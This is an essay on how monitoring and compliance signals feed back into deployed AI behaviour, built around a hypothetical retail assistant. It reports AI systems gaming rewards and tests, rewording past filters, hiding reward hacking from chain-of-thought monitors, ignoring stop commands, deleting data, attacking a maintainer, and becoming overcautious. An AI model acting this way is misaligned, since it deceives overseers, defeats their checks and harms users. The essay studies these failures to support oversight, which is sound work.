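# Stability of feedback loops when deployed AI systems adapt to monitoring and compliance signals

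## How monitoring signals become part of the system they measure

Organisations keep measuring AI systems after deploying them. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) flag answers that seem to break a rule, auditors read samples of conversations, users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and compliance staff count breaches. Each measurement is a monitoring signal. Those that show whether behaviour met a rule, such as a violation rate or a blocked action, are also compliance signals. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, gives two reasons for collecting these signals: to learn whether risks materialise, and to give developers information from real use that they can feed back into safeguards and new systems. Once developers do so, the signals help shape the behaviour that later monitoring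 measures.

A feedback path is a route by which a signal changes later behaviour. It may run through the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), its prompts, its memory, an alarm threshold or the decisions of staff. The *Introduction* to FBSwiki, the online companion to a control-engineering textbook, defines feedback as an interaction in which systems influence each other; the loop is closed when the influence runs in a cycle and open when something interrupts that cycle. A closed loop is stable if it tends to return to a fixed point after a disturbance, whether or not that point is a good one.

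### A customer-service assistant and its weekly count

A hypothetical retailer uses a language model, given some company instructions, to answer questions about orders and refunds. Policy forbids this assistant to promise refunds after thirty days. A classifier reads every conversation and flags apparent breaches, and each Monday staff receive the number of flags per 10,000 conversations, which is now 60. Earlier manual checks showed that the classifier raises about 40 false alarms per 10,000 conversations even when the assistant follows the policy, so staff aim for 40. The figure falls well below 40 when the assistant has become so overcautious that it avoids discussing refunds at all, including those the company owes.

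The behaviour in this loop is what the assistant promises, which nobody observes in full. The classifier is the sensor, with its blind spots, and the target is a count of 40. The update rule turns the gap between the count and the target into a change. Staff tighten or loosen the instructions, or retrain the model on newer conversations that reviewers have corrected. The delay is the number of updates staff make before the effect of an earlier one shows up in the count. Donella Meadows, a systems analyst, described much the same structure in a household thermostat, which has a temperature setting, a device that detects departures from it, and a furnace.

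If staff filed the count and did nothing, there would be no feedback loop. Retraining does not necessarily create one either. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) points out that a model that learns from new data is still an open-loop system, with memory, if its decisions do not affect that data. The retailer could retrain every week on its new product catalogue without creating any of the problems below.

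### Settling, swinging and running away

How the count changes depends on how strongly staff correct it and how old their information is. In the table, the count had been 60 for some weeks before the first correction.

| Updates made | Staff close half the gap, using the current count | Staff close the whole gap, using a count one update old | Staff correct by 2.2 times the gap, using the current count |
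|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 16 |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | 69 |
| 3 | 43 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | 41 | 40 | 81 |
| 5 | 41 | 60 | 0 |

If each adjustment closes half the remaining gap, each change in behaviour is half the size of the one before. The loop gain, which is the size of a change divided by the size of the previous one, is therefore 0.5. A simple loop settles when the magnitude of its gain is below one, so this one settles.

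Closing the whole gap at each update is the better policy if the count is current, because the first correction brings it to 40 and it stays there. If reviewers need a week to confirm the flags, the first correction still brings the count to 40, but the figure staff see the next Monday is 60, so they tighten the instructions again and drive the count to 20. Two updates later they are loosening instructions that they did not need to tighten again, and by the fifth update the count is back at 60. The cycle then repeats indefinitely. Meadows experienced the same problem in an old London hotel, where the shower took at least a minute to respond to the taps and she was alternately scalded and frozen.

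In the last column the corrections are too strong. Each change is 1.2 times the size of the last and in the opposite direction, so the swings grow until the count hits zero. A real loop that runs away also tends to end up stuck at a limit or swinging between two limits. Every correction in the column pointed towards the target, which supports the warning by Pagan and colleagues that negative feedback, the kind that opposes a deviation, does not guarantee stability.

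### Why enforcement overshoots and approval amplifies

The table describes enforcement. This kind of compliance signal usually counteracts the behaviour that triggers it, because more flags lead to more restraint. It therefore typically fails by overshooting, which in this case harms the customers whose valid refund claims the assistant rejects in weeks when the count is 20.

Approval ratings have the opposite effect. Suppose the retailer also collects thumbs-up ratings and retrains each month, weighting each kind of answer by the approval it earned. At first, one answer in a hundred is warm, flattering and vague about the thirty-day rule, and customers approve of such answers twice as often as plain ones. The flattering kind makes up about 2 per cent of answers after one round of retraining, 4 per cent after two, 7 per cent after three and more than half after seven. Early on the loop gain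 is close to two, and growth slows only because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent. The loop amplifies whatever customers happen to like and has no target to overshoot.

Developers of language models do something close to this on purpose. In reinforcement learning, software adjusts a model so that outputs with a higher numerical score, the reward, become more likely. When the aim is human approval, developers commonly fit a second model, the reward model, to people's past preferences and use its scores as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which training against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered performance on a stronger, "gold-standard" one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of why checking the reward before training may not reveal the problem. The reward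 is 60 per cent true acceptability and 40 per cent a spurious score, and it correlates with acceptability across the model's ordinary outputs. Training then shifts probability onto an output that scores highest because of the spurious part but was initially too rare to spoil the correlation.

Predictions that affect people's behavior can become more or less accurate as a result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give an example of each in *Performative Prediction*. When a video service predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A forecast of light traffic, however, draws drivers onto the road, so the forecast turns out to be wrong.

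The rule of thumb that enforcement opposes a behavior and approval reinforces it has exceptions. Police departments that use crime predictions to direct patrols record crime mainly where the patrols go. They then use those records to send patrols back to the same streets, so the enforcement signal reinforces itself. *KYA* (2026) raises a similar concern about its software layer for supervising autonomous agents. The system proposes new risk weights after a serious incident, but a human operator must approve each one, because if the system adjusted the weights automatically, a single false alarm could weaken the safeguards without anyone noticing.

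### The right number over the wrong behaviour

A loop can also settle exactly on target while the behavior it is meant to prevent continues. Suppose the retailer's classifier relies heavily on phrases like "I will refund you". Each week, staff keep the instructions that lower the count, and they end up with a version that has the assistant write "you should see that money again soon". The classifier then flags only the 40 false alarms. The assistant still promises refunds to customers outside the thirty days, but because the count is at its target, staff have no reason under the update rule to change anything.

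Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports a case from a production system that identified defects and gave reasons, which another model judged. An automatic prompt revision adopted the vocabulary the judge favoured, and the pass rate for the reasons rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. This is one incident without a controlled comparison, but it shows that this can happen without retraining, through a few lines of text that the system reuses on every later input. Anyone checking only for changes to the model's weights would have missed it.

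The flag count and the pass rate are both proxy measures, quantities that stand in for something harder to observe. Earning a high training score in a way that the designers did not intend is known as reward hacking, and the general principle behind it is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's own remark, from 1975, concerned statistical regularities, which he expected to collapse once somebody leaned on them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of agents that are part of the world they act on, takes over from Manheim and Garrabrant a list of four mechanisms, and the retailer could meet every one:

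- Regressional: some versions of the instructions had a low count partly by luck, and staff who pick the lowest count pick the luck along with the compliance.
- Extremal: strong pressure produces conversations unlike any on which staff tested the classifier, where its old accuracy is no guide.
- Causal: short answers contained fewer violations in the past, so staff demand short answers, but brevity was never what kept the promises within policy.
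- Adversarial: customers who want a refund work out which wordings get one without raising a flag.

The amount of damage depends on how the measurement error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. When the discrepancy is normally distributed, the law has only a weak effect. When it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge successes, and among the top-scoring cases a higher score goes with a worse result. Wahi describes the harmless extreme, in which every answer's score is too high by the same amount. Selecting on that score does no harm because it still ranks the answers correctly. The retailer can therefore tell rather little from a classifier's average accuracy about whether it is safe to optimise against, because one large blind spot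 that the assistant can reach matters more than a modest error spread evenly over everything.

Feedback loops like these can settle into outcomes that nobody chose, even when a flawed proxy isn't the cause. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size. Users who received no recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was already larger. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89, and it stayed at that size. Feedback can also correct errors. In another of their simulations, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest, and clicks on its recommendations corrected the estimate.

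A model is performatively stable when retraining leaves it unchanged because it is already the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, since the data never contradict the model. A better model may exist, but the data from the current one will not reveal it.

### Drift from outside and drift from the loop itself

So far, only the feedback loop has changed the count, but in practice changes in the outside world affect it too. Drift is a lasting change in a system's behaviour or in the data it receives, compared with a fixed baseline. It has two sources that call for different responses.

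If a rival closes and its customers arrive with unfamiliar complaints, the retailer's flags may rise for reasons unrelated to the assistant. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) formalises this point. Behaviour depends jointly on code, data, model and prompt, and a combination that passed its tests can later leave the acceptable range even if nobody has changed any of them.

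Self-induced drift comes from the system's own earlier outputs or from the response to them. For example, customers discover that the word "faulty" gets a refund and tell each other, and within a month its use is widespread. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) gives the example of a house-price model that learns partly from its own predictions, because its training data include purchases it recommended. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives examples from hospitals, which face external and self-induced drift at once. An ageing population changes which patients a hospital sees, and so does a model that predicts readmission, because staff give extra care to the patients it marks as high-risk and some of those patients are then not readmitted.

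The distinction matters because teams usually respond to either kind of drift by retraining the model. Retraining updates the model to match outside drift, which would have happened anyway. But when the drift is self-induced, each new model changes the data again, so retraining may increase the drift it is meant to track. The two kinds look alike on a dashboard. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) note in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that both can be present in one data stream and that ordinary drift detectors cannot distinguish which of them triggered an alarm. If a Monday count rises from 40 to 55, the retailer may need to update the assistant, or last month's update may have caused the rise.

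### Four fields without a common theory

Four bodies of work can help people who run such a loop. Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning that Perdomo and colleagues founded in 2020, studies predictions that change what they predict. Control engineers have long worked on keeping closed loops stable and know the harm that misused feedback can do; FBSwiki lists instability and the spread of sensor noise into the rest of the system. Most of the evidence about reward hacking comes from research on language-model training. The obligation to keep measuring comes from product regulation. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) argues that organisations should treat compliance as a continuous signal from production data, because an audit before release captures the system on only one day, and it reads the EU AI Act as requiring continuous monitoring.

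No single theory covers the whole loop. Pagan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a rigorous understanding of feedback in automated decision-making was missing, and they contributed a classification of feedback loops. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) models AI governance as a control loop with late and noisy observations, but it presents the model as an illustration and does not claim to guarantee stability. The best-known convergence result in performative prediction assumes that the loss function (the measure of error that training minimises) has a single well-defined minimum, which is not the case when training large neural networks. At the workshops behind the NIST report, participants named Goodhart's law as a major obstacle to monitoring, and one asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects the monitoring of drift. Rao and colleagues list that question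 among the field's unsolved difficulties and do not answer it.

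## Finding every path by which a signal changes behaviour

The retailer knew about its weekly flag count because staff acted on it every Monday. Other paths are easier to miss, and people have to know a loop exists before they can calculate whether it settles or stop it if it doesn't. So the first job for whoever runs the system is to list every path, recording the signal, what it can change, how soon the change shows up in behaviour, and who can switch the path off.

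### Searching from both ends

The first step is to list the signals. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes some that ordinary operation already produces: whether a customer accepted the proposed solution, whether an employee had to edit the draft before sending it, and whether the finished work passed its compliance checks. Error messages, refusals and blocked actions should also be listed if the model can read them, because any text in a language model's input can change what it writes next.

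That search finds the paths somebody designed. Others exist by accident, as when a training pipeline shows graders the model's private reasoning. The way to find these is to list everything in the system that can change and identify what writes to it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sorts the changeable parts of an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps) into the model's weights, its memory, its tools and skills, and the workflow that passes work between steps or between agents. In a monitored system, the monitor and the rules that staff apply can also change.

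For some agents, the backward search can start with a folder of text files. *ZoneClaw* (2026) describes OpenClaw, an agent that operates a computer on its owner's behalf and keeps its instructions, memory, tool notes and persona in files such as AGENTS.md, MEMORY.md, TOOLS.md and SOUL.md. The agent can edit these files, and OpenClaw loads them into later sessions. Each file is therefore a path by which something the agent reads in one session can affect what it does in another, even though the owner may think of the file as configuration.

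The monitor is the easiest part to leave off the list. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) is a detector that compares prompts with stored example texts and raises an alert when an agent seems to be straying from its role. Users mark each alert as correct or false, a retraining command adjusts the examples to fit, and a test then runs both the old and new sets to check that the detector has not got worse. This loop changes the number of alerts without changing the agent, so anyone who treats that number as a measure of the agent's behaviour will see an improvement or a decline that never happened.

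The off-switch column should name a person who has tested the switch. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 publicly reported incidents. In one, ChatGPT addressed users by first names it had inferred from earlier conversations, including users who had turned off memory and personalisation. In another, an agent began deleting a woman's email, and the stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 messages.

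"Off" can also mean either stopping the system from storing anything new or stopping it from using what it has already stored, and the first does not achieve the second. Chen and colleagues point out that a stored item can have no influence for a long time, then regain it when a search retrieves the item. By then the agent may have condensed it into a general rule or passed it to another agent. Their review of 683 papers found plenty of work on blocking bad entries, but little evidence on repairing whatever was derived from them.

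Each path in the inventory is a guess until someone tests it. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a test for memory entries. The tester neutralises one entry, runs the agent again, and checks whether its next action differs in the choice of tool, the details passed to the tool or the structure of the steps. The tester also checks for changed consequences, such as a security violation disappearing or a failed task now succeeding. The same comparison should work for other paths. If the retailer suspects that blocked messages are changing how its assistant writes, it can hide the block notices from the assistant in a random tenth of conversations and compare its writing there with its writing in the rest.

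### From seconds to months

Sorting the list by speed shows who could step in. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) separates immediate feedback, such as a rejection or an undo, from the outcome of a whole task and from trust that builds or erodes across sessions. A deployed system also has slower paths, such as retraining and policy revision. An agent that reads an error and tries again does so in seconds, too fast for human review, so only an automatic limit will help. Retraining on live use takes hours or days, so an engineer has time to hold back a release if something raises an alarm. Revising a policy takes months, which leaves ample time to deliberate, but so much else changes meanwhile that staff may not connect an effect with its cause.

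The slowest paths run through people and would not appear on a diagram of the data pipeline. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot spent much of a two-hour conversation declaring its love for a journalist. Wang and colleagues record a cap on session length as the remedy. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Amazon had suffered at least one similar disruption in the preceding months, but it tightened its review requirements only after this one. In both cases, people responded to a report of bad behaviour by changing the conditions under which the system worked, not its weights.

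### Cursor's five-hour loop

The best public description of a fast retraining loop comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explained how the company retrains Composer, its own coding model, on the responses of the people using it. ("RL" is reinforcement learning.)

Software in the editor records what users do with Composer's output. A data pipeline turns billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these interactions into rewards, and the trainer uses them to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions. If the results are good, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

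The hurry is partly due to the delay discussed in the previous section. Composer usually gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, so with a short cycle nearly all the data come from the version that is about to be updated. Jackson and colleagues write that older data would make training harder and increase the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that his team has been shortening the cycle for stability but will have to lengthen it again as the model takes on longer tasks.

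Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving some users the retrained model and others the old one. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and latency, the wait for an answer, fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains are modest, and Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error. Cassano would not describe the reward in detail, but said that the live training uses signs that a user was "happy or sad" about an output. A dissatisfied message is surely such a sign, and an edit that survives may be another. If so, the first two gains are on measures that training was designed to improve, which makes them weaker evidence of a better model than the same gains on a measure kept out of training.

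Cassano says that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the two. The test suite used before release is also a simulated environment, so a version could pass it and still misbehave with users. In the same interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, Cursor's infrastructure supplier, points out that a failure in simulation only wastes some computing time, whereas a failure in live training affects somebody who is trying to work.

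Jackson and colleagues describe two faults that developed in this loop. The first involved tool calls, which Composer issues to read files and run commands. To clean the data, the pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, leaving an example out of the data has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. Suppose a success gets a reward of +1 and a failure −1. On a task where the model succeeds three times in ten, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a broken call, which is left out, gets 0. Training therefore favours the broken call on every task with a success rate below a half. Cursor's fix was to put the broken calls back into the data as negative examples.

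The second fault was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it did not write. This fault was harder to spot because asking questions seemed polite, and Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But asking another question never lost more reward than it saved, so training kept favouring questions and the share of responses with an edit kept falling. Staff noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward function, after which the share stabilised.

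Cursor's team argues, optimistically, that a model that cheats in a simulation scores higher, while real users who want to get something done will complain. Each attempt at cheating therefore amounts to a bug report. This is true of faults that annoy people but not of wrong answers that please them, as OpenAI discovered with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025. It is also unclear whether complaints uncovered either of Cursor's own faults. Staff noticed the editing rate because they were monitoring it.

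Every filter, exclusion and conversion between the user and the trainer should have its own entry in the inventory. A single line reading "user feedback changes the weights" would have hidden both faults, which were in a rule for discarding data and in the formula that turned edits into reward.

### Trying again within a task

An agent can also adapt in seconds, with its weights fixed. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes reward hacking during training from reward hacking in use, where feedback accumulates in the model's context (the text it is currently working from) and later outputs adjust to it. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) gave the second kind its usual name, "in-context reward hacking".

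Suppose the retailer installs a filter that blocks any message promising a late refund and notifies the assistant so that it can try again. The filter blocks "I will refund you" and the next draft, but lets through the third, "you should see that money again soon". The assistant arrives at this wording while the customer waits, whereas staff in the earlier example needed weeks of revising instructions.

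Retrying weakens a filter even if the assistant learns nothing from the notices. If a filter catches 95 per cent of forbidden drafts, and each draft has the same independent chance of slipping past, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10 per cent with two attempts and 40 per cent with ten. An assistant that adjusts its wording to the notices will get a draft through more often. The retailer should therefore limit the number of retries. It should also keep the blocked drafts, because the final message on its own looks as if it passed on the first attempt.

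Experiments with coding models show that feedback can also mislead a model that has no way of cheating. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test results for programs they had written and let them revise only the programs. Even the latest models often changed correct programs that they should have left alone, and adding examples of faulty tests to the training data removed only some of this behaviour. An operator whose compliance checks sometimes raise false alarms should likewise expect a model to replace some correct answers with wrong ones that pass.

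An agent with access to more than its own answer may find an easier way to score well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports on agents that could read earlier evaluation results left in their workspace. One agent's recorded reasoning shows it finding the expected answer and planning to output that exact text. The affected runs scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract-analysis tasks, while the same skill scored 68.1 per cent in a clean environment without tools. The evaluators found out by luck, because the runs had passed a case that contained a mistake and was impossible to pass honestly. Other operators could include such a case on purpose to detect this kind of cheating.

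### Notes that outlast the task

An assistant normally loses its context when a conversation ends, so the next customer gets the same assistant as before. But an agent that records what worked in a memory store will carry the lesson into later conversations, and if many copies share the store, the lesson will reach all of them.

Agents can perform better when they save lessons from feedback. Tablan and colleagues gave an agent four attempts at each of 97 simulated banking tasks and let it write a short rule to memory after every attempt. When it learned only whether it had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory. When it was also shown the correct actions after a failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and the feedback they gave was always right, whereas real customers are sometimes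 wrong. As a sensible precaution, their agent can save nothing until the task is over, which keeps a confident mistake made mid-conversation out of its memory.

The same mechanism can erode safe behaviour. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent write notes summarising its strategies over three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, then asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of the requests before it had any notes and 54.4 per cent with them in view. The share of attempts that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references and decide independently raised refusals to 66.9 per cent.

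They also ran a simulation that closely resembled the retailer's situation. A customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of conversation and stored its actions and the ratings it received. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten queries. Its behaviour was steady until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had shortly before granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and begun to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. This is one run with ten test queries, so the exact timing means little. But it suggests that steady past behaviour is weak evidence that a system with memory will stay safe, because the system can learn a harmful rule from a single conversation.

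*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's notes affect its behaviour through their content or only because a long block of text distracts the model. The agents gathered notes only from harmless tasks and then faced harmful ones in a web browser. GPT-4o carried out 37 per cent of the harmful tasks without notes and 51 per cent with them. When extra system instructions of the same length replaced the notes, the figure was 38 per cent. The increase therefore came from the notes' content, probably because notes from completed tasks describe how to get things done and contain no examples of declining.

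All seven models in the study became less safe, and none recovered as the agents continued. Failure rates rose early and stayed high, and in runs of more than 800 steps safety kept declining. Storing examples of refusals limited the harm, but the agents then began to refuse legitimate requests as well. A retailer that tried this could end up back with the overcautious assistant that will not discuss refunds the company owes.

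*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) used much newer models than those experiments, and an ordinary signal. An agent doing a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, asked the user to confirm. The user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent finished the job and wrote itself a note. In a fresh session with the note loaded, the agent was given a simulated task with much higher stakes, where it should have checked before acting. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never skipped the check. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66 to 81 per cent of episodes and Opus in 35 to 58 per cent, depending on the kind of task.

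Much of the problem came from how the agents wrote their notes. Of 599 notes, 93 per cent gave broader permission than the user had. For example, "no need to ask" about one chore was recorded as a standing preference for never confirming anything. Unsafe actions were usually less common when the agents received the raw transcript instead of the note, but the rate was still 10 to 60 per cent, so faithful records help but do not solve the problem. Staff would have to test the agent with the notes loaded rather than rely on reading them, because how broad a note looked did not consistently predict how much harm it did.

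In the same study, agents that had spent time legitimately updating outdated software tests became more likely to alter correct ones. On a benchmark whose tests can only be passed by cheating, memory notes of this kind raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 per cent. They barely affected Claude Fable 5 on that benchmark, but after users had complained about feedback that was too soft, its notes led it to find flaws in more than half of a set of sound arguments.

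Notes about a user can also make a model more flattering. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that personal memories raised the rate of sycophantic failures, in which a model agrees with the user against the evidence, from 19.3 per cent to between 37.5 and 44.9 per cent. The signal here is what users say about themselves, not a rating or reward, so an inventory that listed only explicit scores would miss this path.

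### When early results decide the direction

A record of past rewards can also make an agent's behaviour depend on the order of its tasks. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) let agents solve mathematics problems either with a coding tool, which was more accurate but cost more, or by reasoning alone. The agents first worked through easy problems, where the tool was rarely worth its cost, and then hard ones, with the earlier results still in their context. A small model trained to use the tool used it on 57.3 per cent of hard problems with no such history and on 17.2 per cent after five easy problems. Its accuracy fell from 59.2 to 45.2 per cent, below that of the same model without that training.

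A second experiment put eight agents in a game where each could collude or abstain. In one version, colluders gained 20 per cent if at least four agents colluded and lost 20 per cent if fewer did, while those who abstained kept what they had. Colluding therefore pays on average only if the chance of reaching four is better than even. Every agent saw what the others had done and earned. When success required two or four colluders, early attempts tended to succeed and collusion spread over three rounds, even among agents trained to avoid it. When it required six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion often fell to nearly zero.

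The agents and the feedback path were the same in both cases. The loop gain was above one when a successful attempt prompted more attempts, and below one when failures discouraged them. In a group of agents with a shared memory, a calm first week is therefore weak evidence of stability if no agent has yet happened on a violation that succeeds. The shared history should have its own line in the inventory, separate from each agent's private notes, because it lets every agent learn from one agent's lucky violation.

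It is hard to say how common any of this is outside the laboratory. Wang and colleagues classed 56 of their 695 incidents as accumulated drift, and 43 of those involved systems whose users took part in every exchange, so drift does not require a high degree of autonomy. Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that adapted to what people said to it, was producing racist abuse within sixteen hours of its release. But Wang and colleagues drew their incidents from press reports, and slow drift in a back-office system would rarely make the news.

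### Instructions that the agent may edit

Memory files hold what an agent has learned, and some agents may also rewrite the file that defines their role. In early 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a long blog post attacking him. His account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), includes the agent's SOUL.md file. The file contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down, and it ended with the words "This file is yours to evolve."

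Nobody has established who wrote the combative lines. The agent's anonymous operator claimed to have given it very little guidance and not to know when "Don't stand down" had entered the file. The maintainer thought there was a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an agent. He thought the file was probably a mixture of the operator's words and the agent's own edits. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". A similar remark produced very broad permissions in the experiments by Liang and colleagues, but nothing shows that it had that effect here.

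A record of each change to the file, showing who made it and when, would have settled much of the dispute. The file included an instruction for the agent to tell its user about any edit, but this relied on the agent to report on itself. An operator who wants to allow such edits can use separate software to save every version where the agent can't access it.

### The retailer's list

The retailer's assistant now has the message filter described above and a memory, which holds notes on individual customers and shared notes on which answers earned a thumbs-up. Staff still adjust the instructions each week and retrain the model each month. The inventory, sorted by speed, might look like this.

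| Signal | What it can change | Time until behaviour changes | Who can switch it off, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the filter blocked a draft | The assistant's next draft | Seconds | Engineer on call, by passing the conversation to a person after the second block |
| A customer's remark, such as "stop asking me questions" | Notes on that customer | The customer's next conversation | Engineer on call, by stopping the assistant from both writing and reading notes |
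| A single thumbs-up | Shared notes on which answers went well | The next conversation with anyone | Engineer on call, in the same way |
| Weekly flag count | The company's instructions | One week, or two if reviewers are late | Compliance manager, by restoring the previous instructions |
| Customers' success with the word "faulty" | What other customers write | A few weeks | Nobody |
| A month of thumbs-up ratings | The model's weights | One month | Head of machine learning, by keeping the current model |
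| Reviewers' verdicts on flagged conversations | The classifier and its threshold | One month | Compliance manager, by keeping the current classifier |
| Cost of refunds, complaints to management | The thirty-day rule | Three to six months | Head of customer service |

The thumbs-up changes the assistant's behaviour through both the monthly retraining and the shared notes. If the head of machine learning stops the retraining because the assistant has become too flattering, thumbs-up ratings will still reinforce flattery through the shared notes, which act faster. The retailer cannot stop customers from discovering what the word "faulty" achieves. It can only watch for this and change the result, for instance by asking for a photograph.

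The list also shows where two paths interfere with each other. Staff aim for a weekly count of 40, the classifier's usual number of false alarms. Suppose the reviewers' verdicts improve the classifier, so that it still catches every real breach but raises only 20 false alarms. A perfectly compliant assistant now produces a count of 20. Staff who have not heard about the new classifier will mistake this for overcaution and loosen the instructions until the count returns to 40. The assistant will then make 20 forbidden promises in every 10,000 conversations. To prevent this, the compliance manager can run both classifiers on the same conversations for a few weeks and change the target on the day the new one takes over.

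## Deciding which signals may be used to train the model

The retailer retrains its assistant every month on thumbs-up ratings, but so far staff have used the classifier's flags only to revise the written instructions. Somebody will eventually suggest training on the flags as well. The classifier already scores every conversation, so subtracting points for flagged answers would require almost nothing extra, and staff could stop rewording the instructions every Monday.

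The retailer also uses the classifier to check whether the assistant follows the refund policy. Once the retailer trains the model on the classifier's verdicts, a low flag count is weaker evidence that the model behaves well. How much weaker depends largely on how heavily the training relies on those verdicts.

### One penalty, two ways to avoid it

Suppose the reward for an answer is

R = T − λM

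where T is the task reward (here, the customer's approval), M is the monitor's score for rule-breaking, and λ is the weight of the penalty. No monitor is perfect, so write its score as M = B − E, where B is how badly the answer really broke the rule and E is the part that the monitor missed. Then

R = T − λB + λE

Training can raise R by reducing the violation or by increasing what the monitor misses. Both changes are weighted by λ, so a heavier penalty increases the incentives to comply and to conceal equally. Training favors whichever change reduces task reward less.

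In the retailer's case, suppose a forbidden promise earns an approval of 1.0 and a correct refusal earns 0.4. The classifier scores a promise it recognises at 0.9, a promise it mostly misses at 0.1 and a refusal at 0. With λ at 1, the rewards are 0.1 for the recognised promise, 0.9 for the missed one and 0.4 for the refusal. The penalty deters promises that the classifier recognises, but a promise it misses now earns the highest reward, so training will favour such promises if the model ever produces one.

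Without the penalty, a fall in M from one month to the next is decent evidence that B fell, because there is little reason for E to have changed. The penalty would make that evidence weaker, since staff would see M fall whether B had fallen or E had changed.

### When a penalty reaches the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This helps monitors because when a model is about to cheat on a task, the plan often appears there first. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed that they had accidentally exposed this text to the programs that compute rewards.

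The clearest result comes from Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The run was small and not part of any production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, the vocabulary of reward hacking became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

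If those solution features track the number of hacks, hacks the model discussed openly fell by only about 10 per cent, while silent hacks roughly quadrupled. Anyone judging the run by the words in the reasoning would have reported a large improvement even though the cheating got worse.

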